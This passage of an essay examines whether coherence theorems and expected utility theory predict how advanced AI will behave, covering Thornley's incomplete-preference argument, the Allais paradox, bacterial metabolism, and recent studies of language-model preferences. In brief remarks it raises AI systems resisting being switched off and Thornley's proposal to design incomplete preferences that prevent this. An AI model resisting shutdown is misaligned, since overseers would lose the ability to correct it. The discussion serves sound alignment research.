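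Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, thought that theorems showing doctors should triage patients by health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that they might help with triage, but expected problems if someone then tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because health points aren't defined at the level of cells and tissues. He thought people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

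Ngo's objection is strongest against the first of Grace's routes, where the agent has to notice a conflict among its own preferences. It is weaker against the other two. A company can see from its bills that its purchasing software pays $6 for a $5 membership, even without a theory of what goes on inside the software. This supports a modest prediction that waste will shrink where makers can measure it and fix it cheaply. On this account, the coherence comes from what the makers keep track of rather than from the nature of intelligence.

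In the same discussion, Grace and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Grace distinguished having goals weakly, as when an agent sometimes takes outcomes into account, from pursuing them consistently and effectively. Both thought coherence arguments give some reason to expect an agent to move from the first to the second. Shah doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all. He questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace then wrote up the position in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* for her research group, AI Impacts, and Shah approved the summary.

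### Thornley's egg and album

*There are no coherence theorems*, posted in February 2023 by the philosopher Elliott Thornley under the name EJT, challenged a premise that Shah and Grace had not questioned. Thornley examined the theorems that people in AI safety cite to link dominated strategies with a failure to maximise expected utility, and found none that establishes that link. Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Arguments about inconsistent bets, like the one with the 60% and 70% coin, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness.

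An agent that has to choose will choose something, but its preferences can still be incomplete. Thornley distinguishes two ways of having no preference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer whichever pot you add a dollar to. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, both before and after you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent it, because the album would have to be worth the same as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar.

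The standard money pump against such a person has two steps. Here A is the egg with the dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is the album.

1. They have A, and someone offers them B for it. They don't prefer A to B, so they may accept.
2. They now have B, and someone offers them A−. They don't prefer B to A−, so they may accept again.

They end with the egg and no dollar, when they could have kept both. But their preferences didn't force them to accept either trade. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing any option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. Having turned down A, which they prefer to A−, they keep the album at the second step. The rule lets them finish with A or B but not A−. Their preferences are still incomplete, and if A had never been on offer, they might have swapped the album for the bare egg.

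The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them. Suppose the rule forbids X at the second step because X is worse than A, and the only alternative, Y, is worse than X. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so an agent that foresaw these options would have kept A. A commenter found a flaw in the rule as first stated. If an agent turns down an option for a gamble and the gamble goes badly, it would be silly to refuse something slightly worse than that option but better than what the agent now has. Thornley agreed, and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the option was turned down.

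The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had defended money pumps for all four axioms in a book, *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), including a pump for completeness in which the agent's preferences do compel each step. According to Thornley, that pump relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it has passed up. Thornley's rule deliberately violates this principle. Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, but the argument about AI depends on predicting that machines will ignore options they have turned down. Thornley sees little reason to expect that of a machine with a memory. He adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

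### The replies to Thornley

Several readers objected to the title. Oliver Habryka said the same reasoning would let someone announce that there are no voting impossibility theorems, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold, and then accuse everyone who had mentioned such theorems of an error. He also thought almost nobody believed the strong claim under attack, since an AI could easily violate the axioms in some tiny matter that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that violates the axioms will follow a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Habryka has a point about the title, but it doesn't affect the argument about completeness.

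Yudkowsky's reply to Thornley began, "Cool, I'll complete it for you then." He said that if you have no preference between two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and you won't object. Adding this to the complete class theorem, he argued, gives a coherence theorem. Thornley pointed out that an agent that follows his rule does object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of something powerful that steers the future, can't be viewed as Bayesian and isn't dominated. Otherwise, he said, one might as well point to a rock, which can't be dominated because it has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent to everything, so its preferences are complete. He offered the A, A− and B agent again, with as much power as you like. Thornley had answered the logical point, but he hadn't given the example Yudkowsky was asking for of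 what such a machine would do.

Other commenters argued that decision theory is only about outward behaviour, and that an agent that remembers what it turned down will, after enough choices, behave as if it had complete preferences. Thornley conceded that this would happen once the agent had made a wide enough variety of choices, though that might take a very long time. He also said that outward behaviour is never enough. For example, if an agent pays to swap vanilla for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, whether it will stop depends on whether it cares about flavours or about sequences of trades. He wrote of coherence arguments, "If we say nothing, we get no predictions out of them." Shah and Ngo had already made the same point with a different argument.

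John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more developed case for completeness in "Why Not Subagents?" (June 2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and argue that the members gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. As an invented example, suppose one member wants apples and the other wants oranges. The agent will be offered either three oranges for one apple or three apples for one orange, with equal probability. Without an agreement, one member will veto whichever offer arrives. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each member expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 of its preferred fruit. The agent then trades as though it had an exchange rate between apples and oranges.

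Thornley's rule keeps an agent from ending up with less than it turned down, but it doesn't stop the agent from missing gains like these. So there is some pressure towards completeness, at least for an agent that expects such offers and can commit to a deal. But Sami Petersen made a formal case for incomplete preferences in "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences" (2023), with a rule for choosing among whole plans that avoids dominated plans.

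Adam Bales examines the general argument in "Will AI Avoid Exploitation?", a philosophy paper that first appeared in 2023. He concludes that even if advanced AI will avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that it will act as if it maximises expected utility, but that we can learn something about how to model such systems from the way the argument fails. Thornley, who saw a draft, said Bales's view of money pumps differed somewhat from his own.

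Thornley's conclusion is narrower than his title. He mainly wanted to deny that an agent which starts with incomplete preferences is bound to end up with complete ones. One commenter suggested that if you build the most powerful agent you can, without understanding it well, you will probably get something very close to an expected utility maximiser. Thornley said this could well be right. He has since proposed deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the preferences would stay incomplete.

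### The prediction that survives

Suppose an AI system wants more of some resource, such as money, and doesn't care how it gains or spends it. Suppose also that its preferences stay the same over time, and that the system or its makers can notice waste and fix it with little effort. Then people should not be able to work out in advance a series of trades that will leave the system with less of the resource and nothing in return. Yudkowsky claimed something close to this in the passage that Ngo criticised in 2019. He said that after strong enough optimisation, we shouldn't expect to be able to predict any particular violation of coherence.

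Whether a behaviour violates the theory's prediction depends mostly on what we assume the system values. Suppose a purchasing program pays a fee to switch from one supplier to a second, then to a third, then back to the first. This violates the prediction if the program values only supplies and money, but not if it also values keeping several suppliers interested. An experimenter has to establish what the program values before the trades begin, using separate evidence, because otherwise any result can be made to fit the theory.

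A bolder version predicts that very capable AI systems will not make the usual human choices in the Allais problem. Most people prefer the certain million in the first case and the less likely but larger prize in the second, so watching humans would lead us to expect the opposite. This prediction also assumes that the system cares about the prizes and not about feeling certain, and that it bases each choice only on what can still happen. Without the second assumption, an agent could move the switch to B, stick to its plan and never pay the second penny. It could then keep making the human choices without being money-pumped.

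Neither version lets us predict whether an AI will care about the distant future or resist being switched off. To predict that, someone has to show that training produces systems that care about outcomes in the world. The coherence theorems can't show this because they assume such preferences.

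## Which predictions have been proposed, and how have they fared?

### The Allais paradox

Economists and psychologists tested expected utility theory on people decades before anyone used it to forecast AI. The best-known test is the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais published in 1953 and Yudkowsky adapted for his primer. In the usual dollar version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

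Many people take the certain million in the first case and try for the $5 million in the second. These choices conflict, as in Yudkowsky's version, because the first implies that 0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m) and the second implies the opposite. *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks* (2026) stresses that the contradiction doesn't depend on the utility function, so even great caution about money can't explain the choices.

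In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky measured how common the pattern is. Of 72 people, 82% preferred a guaranteed 2,400 Israeli pounds to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When Kahneman and Tversky removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred the remaining 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400.

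Here the theory made a risky prediction before the data came in, and the prediction failed. The prediction also assumed that people care only about the money they end up with. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that the usual choices satisfy the independence axiom if utility can also depend on what the person would have got by choosing differently. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes the philosopher Isaac Levi's alternative, which keeps independence but drops the assumption that people can compare any two options. Either change may be right about human psychology, but someone who makes it after seeing the choices has not predicted them.

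The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of expected utility theory who had his own axioms for it, at first made the Allais choices himself. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he describes rewriting the gambles as 100 numbered lottery tickets, seeing the inconsistency and changing his mind. Yudkowsky would expect a clever agent to correct itself this way, although doing so took Savage some work.

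Yudkowsky's looser version, that people want some things more than others and think some possibilities more likely than others, is consistent with these results, since Allais's subjects do both. But it also holds in Kahneman and Tversky's rival theory, in which people give too much weight to certainty and to small probabilities. The looser version therefore can't count as evidence for the expected utility formula, and people violate the part of the formula that goes beyond common sense.

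### Prices inside a bacterium

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a very different prediction in the comments on the 2021 transcript. A bacterium needs amino acids, membrane lipids and other substances, including ATP, the molecule that carries its energy. It can often convert one of these substances into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to every such substance, or metabolite, so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

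Suppose the cell can make B from A by spending ATP, and can also turn B back into A:

A + ATP → B

B → A

If both reactions run, the first requires v(A) + v(ATP) ≤ v(B), and the second requires v(B) ≤ v(A). Together, these imply v(ATP) ≤ 0, assuming spent ATP is worth nothing. But the cell needs ATP for nearly everything, so it should shut one of the reactions down.

Predicting that a cell won't waste fuel by running reactions in a circle doesn't require utility theory. The theory adds that a single list of values for substances should account for any number of reactions at once. Linear algebra shows that such a list, with every value positive, exists exactly when no combination of the running reactions, in any proportions, leaves the cell with less of one substance and no more of any other. A biologist could therefore look for waste that is spread over twenty reactions and wouldn't be visible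 in any two of them.

The example so far involves no uncertainty. Wentworth said that expected utility itself becomes relevant when an organism stores resources. The value of a stored resource should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might meet next, with the same weights for every resource. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reserve is worth 1 in good times and 5 in a famine, and another is worth 2 and 4. If the cell treats the first as worth 2, it is giving famine a weight of 25%, so it should treat the second as worth 2.5.

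Wentworth said he had seen no empirical results on whether these predictions hold, and asked people to count them as advance predictions. They also assume that natural selection has made bacteria use resources efficiently, so they don't follow from the theory alone. Ngo called the proposal "a very useful example of an advance prediction" and thought that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to close the gap between Yudkowsky's views and most other people's.

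Biologists already knew much about these energy-burning loops, which they call futile cycles. In their review *Energetics of bacterial growth* (1995), James Russell and Gregory Cook concluded that bacteria with more energy than they can use for growth seem to spill some of it. They found little proof that futile cycles of enzymes matter much, but reported that bacteria can burn ATP by moving potassium, ammonia or protons back and forth across the cell membrane. Petersen and colleagues (2000) later traced labelled carbon through *Corynebacterium glutamicum* and found it running opposing reactions at the same time, which uses up ATP. These findings show that the simple prediction is false as a strict rule.

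It does better as a claim about where selection leads. Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) used a model of *E. coli* metabolism to calculate the fastest growth the bacteria could achieve on glycerol. The bacteria grew more slowly at first, but reached the calculated rate after 40 days of selection for growth, or about 700 generations. The calculation is a linear optimisation, which implies a value for each metabolite, much like Wentworth's values. This is a good advance prediction, although the researchers had to choose growth as the goal and select for it.

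Wentworth's fallback prediction for cases like the membrane cycles was that a cell that seems to waste resources is probably doing something useful with them that we haven't understood. The commenter adamShimi objected that this sounded like saying the theory would stand even if the prediction failed. Wentworth answered that the fallback is falsifiable too, because if people examine the anomaly and find nothing new going on, that is "a very big strike against expected utility theory". Another commenter compared this to thermodynamics. If he saw an engine that seemed to beat the theoretical limit on efficiency, he would look for a hidden source of energy, though enough such engines would eventually convince him that the limit can be beaten.

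The fallback is reasonable but easy to abuse. Russell and Cook considered several possible benefits of spilling energy, including protection from toxic by-products, and a determined defender of the theory can always think of another. Someone could test it properly by naming the benefit first, then disabling the cycle and checking whether the altered bacteria do worse in the conditions where the cycle should help.

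Even a complete success would give Yudkowsky only part of what he needs. Wentworth distinguishes coherence from consequentialism, and thinks a system can have either without much of the other. For example, a bacterium could make perfectly consistent trade-offs without planning anything.

### Reinforcement learning

In another comment thread, a reader asked whether Ngo would accept the successes of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Much of the field rests on the Bellman equation:

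V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)]

The value of a situation s is the immediate reward R for the best action a, plus the expected value of the next situation s′ multiplied by a discount factor γ. This factor is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. For example, suppose a robot in a corridor gets a reward of 10 for stepping through the exit, and γ is 0.9. The spot beside the exit is worth 10, the one before it 9 and the one before that 8.1. The program can start with random values and keep correcting each one based on its neighbours until they are all consistent. Choosing the action with the highest value is then optimal. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games used a neural network to estimate such values.

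The reader thought this was at least as good as Ngo's own example, the central limit theorem. Ngo found the suggestion helpful, but said he would need to think much more before forming a strong opinion on how far it supported Yudkowsky's uses of the theory.

Engineers used the equation to build maximisers, and the programs often worked, so the theory is useful for design. But this only slightly supports Yudkowsky's claim that something like expected utility would turn up in a large network that nobody had designed that way. In these programs, the engineers supplied the reward and wrote the consistency condition into the training.

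### The stated preferences of language models

Large language models come closer to the machine Yudkowsky described in 2021, a network that starts to solve novel problems and tends to weigh outcomes by how likely they are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this fairly directly. They took 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, presenting the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for noise:

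P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve.

Utility functions fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, like the pizza toppings, fell below 1%, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also offered lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the weighted average over individual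 candidates.

This is probably the strongest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. He made the forecast more than three years earlier, and a model that ignored unlikely outcomes would have fitted the data worse. The main doubt is whether the AI models follow the rule because powerful problem-solving requires it. They were trained on many textbooks that recommend calculating expected values, so they may have learned the rule from those instead.

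One result in the same paper points the other way. When models chose between $1,000 now and another sum later, GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to, and larger models fitted this pattern more closely. A hyperbolic discounter might, for instance, divide a sum by one plus the number of months' delay. It would prefer $100 now to $150 next month (100 against 75), but $150 in thirteen months to $100 in twelve (10.7 against 7.7). A year later it would want to switch to the $100, and somebody could charge it for switching. The experiment always compared a delayed sum with an immediate one, so it didn't test whether the models' preferences would reverse in this way.

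*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) disputes the idea that each model has one utility function plus noise. The researchers gave seven models every pair from four sets of 50 items: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They reasoned that if a model usually picks i over j and j over k, it should pick i over k at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise would explain, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often explained the choices better than a single ranking.

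The rule is slightly stricter than what *Utility Engineering* assumes, so breaking it doesn't necessarily refute the paper. *Utility Engineering* lets the utilities of some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1.1, 1 and 0, and the first varies with a standard deviation of 3 while the others hardly vary. The second beats the third almost always, but the first beats the third only 64% of the time. This breaks the rule even though the averages form a perfect ranking. Some violations are more serious. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking can produce those three choices.

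Chawla and colleagues also found several rankings in some models' answers about city populations, where there is only one right order. That looks more like gaps in knowledge than conflicting values. The models they tested were also fairly small, and *Utility Engineering* suggests that small models should have more cycles.

A related problem arises when models estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a kettle and $25 for a toaster, it should also estimate that they would pay $15 to swap the toaster for the kettle. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) concluded in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function faithfully summarises such judgments. However, these are guesses about someone else's preferences, so they reveal little about what the models themselves value.

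In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models complied more often when they reasoned at length before answering. One small model, Qwen3, switched sharply from a sure sum to a gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher, and weighted outcomes almost exactly by their stated probabilities, unlike Kahneman and Tversky's subjects. But it also strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown one, which is hard to reconcile with the theory unless it believed the unknown odds were worse. When prompted to be mildly afraid, it never gambled. If a few words in a prompt can change a system's preferences that much, you can't predict much about its later choices from its current utility function.

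### From preferences to conduct

All these experiments rely on what models answer when asked to choose. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but this still tests what models say rather than what they do. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Mind the Gap* that forcing a choice between two options distorts measurements of the gap between what models endorse and what they choose in context.

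Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect the quality of their work. They first fitted a ranking of outcomes for each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, supposedly for a competition. The models were told that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges compared 8,400 pairs of pieces. The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the models' preferences had no detectable effect on quality.

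The models could have done better work, because when they were simply told to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. They didn't ignore the sponsor altogether either. When the prize money would go to something harmful, their work got worse and won only 40.5%. An expected utility maximiser that believed the story and cared about the outcomes it ranked should have tried harder for the ones it preferred. Perhaps the models didn't believe the story. A simpler reading is that the ranking describes how they answer questions about outcomes, not what they are trying to bring about.

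Other experiments find that models' stated preferences sometimes carry over into their behavior, though nobody can yet say reliably when. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money.

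A better test of the formula measures probabilities separately from choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026) asked four model configurations for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained the decisions. If those costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, a consistent decision-maker will diagnose illness when its probability is above 50%, rule it out below 12.5%, and defer in between.

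Three costs can't fit every pattern of decisions. A model that diagnosed illness at a 40% probability and deferred at 60% would contradict the theory whatever positive costs it had, so Shah's trick of writing each action into the utility function doesn't work here. Yamin and colleagues found substantial but imperfect consistency, and every model struggled to describe the costs that explained its decisions, which is a good reason not to rely on asking models what their costs are.

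Yudkowsky's forecast also concerns long plans, and there the evidence goes against him. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models on the same problems at least 30 times each and split their errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is a consistent mistake, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, all of it variance. A system competently pursuing the wrong goal should make errors like the first model's.

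The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held for science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. It also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain it. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors tended to be less consistent, though the trend was noisy. When the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, the larger ones learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

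None of this tests the axioms, because a model can have consistent preferences and still act on them erratically. Variance can also account for a larger share of a model's errors even when the model makes far fewer errors overall. Hägele and colleagues studied models from 2025 on tasks with clear targets, and they worry that bias would dominate where people specify the goal badly. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, and they expect other kinds of error correction to do the same. This matters for mathematics, where a computer can check every step.

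### Two forecasts about mathematics and science

Ngo and Yudkowsky did make advance predictions in a further transcript, which MIRI published in February 2022. Yudkowsky accepted the value of such predictions there, counting GPT-3 as some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have predicted something like it. When asked about his own record, Yudkowsky couldn't think of any particular predictions from 2008 to 2015 about what AI would do before it became generally intelligent. He said his model wasn't meant for predicting that.

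The two then discussed which kinds of work require deep thought. Ngo's advance prediction was that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", though he expected this to need new techniques. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was shallower than science, though he noted that AI had mastered Go but not mathematics. He was pretty sure that GPT-4 wouldn't write "totally reasonable science papers that are actually correct", and mostly doubted that a GPT-5 with the same architecture, more layers and more training would. He couldn't absolutely rule out that people would find a way to do it with shallow methods within five years.

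AI has now come a long way in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

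So AI can do mathematics of this difficulty, as Ngo's comparison with Go suggested, but the proof doesn't show whether it did so shallowly. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had given a test for shallowness, and Yudkowsky had said beforehand that a system able to do real science would probably have learned something deep on the way. His forecast about GPT-4 held up. His forecast about GPT-5 is harder to score, because OpenAI trained that model to reason at length rather than simply adding layers to GPT-3.

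Neither man derived his forecast from expected utility theory. Ngo reasoned by analogy from chess and Go, and Yudkowsky from his picture of how scientists think. The theory couldn't have helped them. An agent can use it to decide how much effort a proof is worth, given the chance of finding one, but not to work out that chance or what sort of network would be needed. In its standard form, the theory assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so an ideal agent would have no use for a proof because it would give each theorem a probability of 1 from the start.
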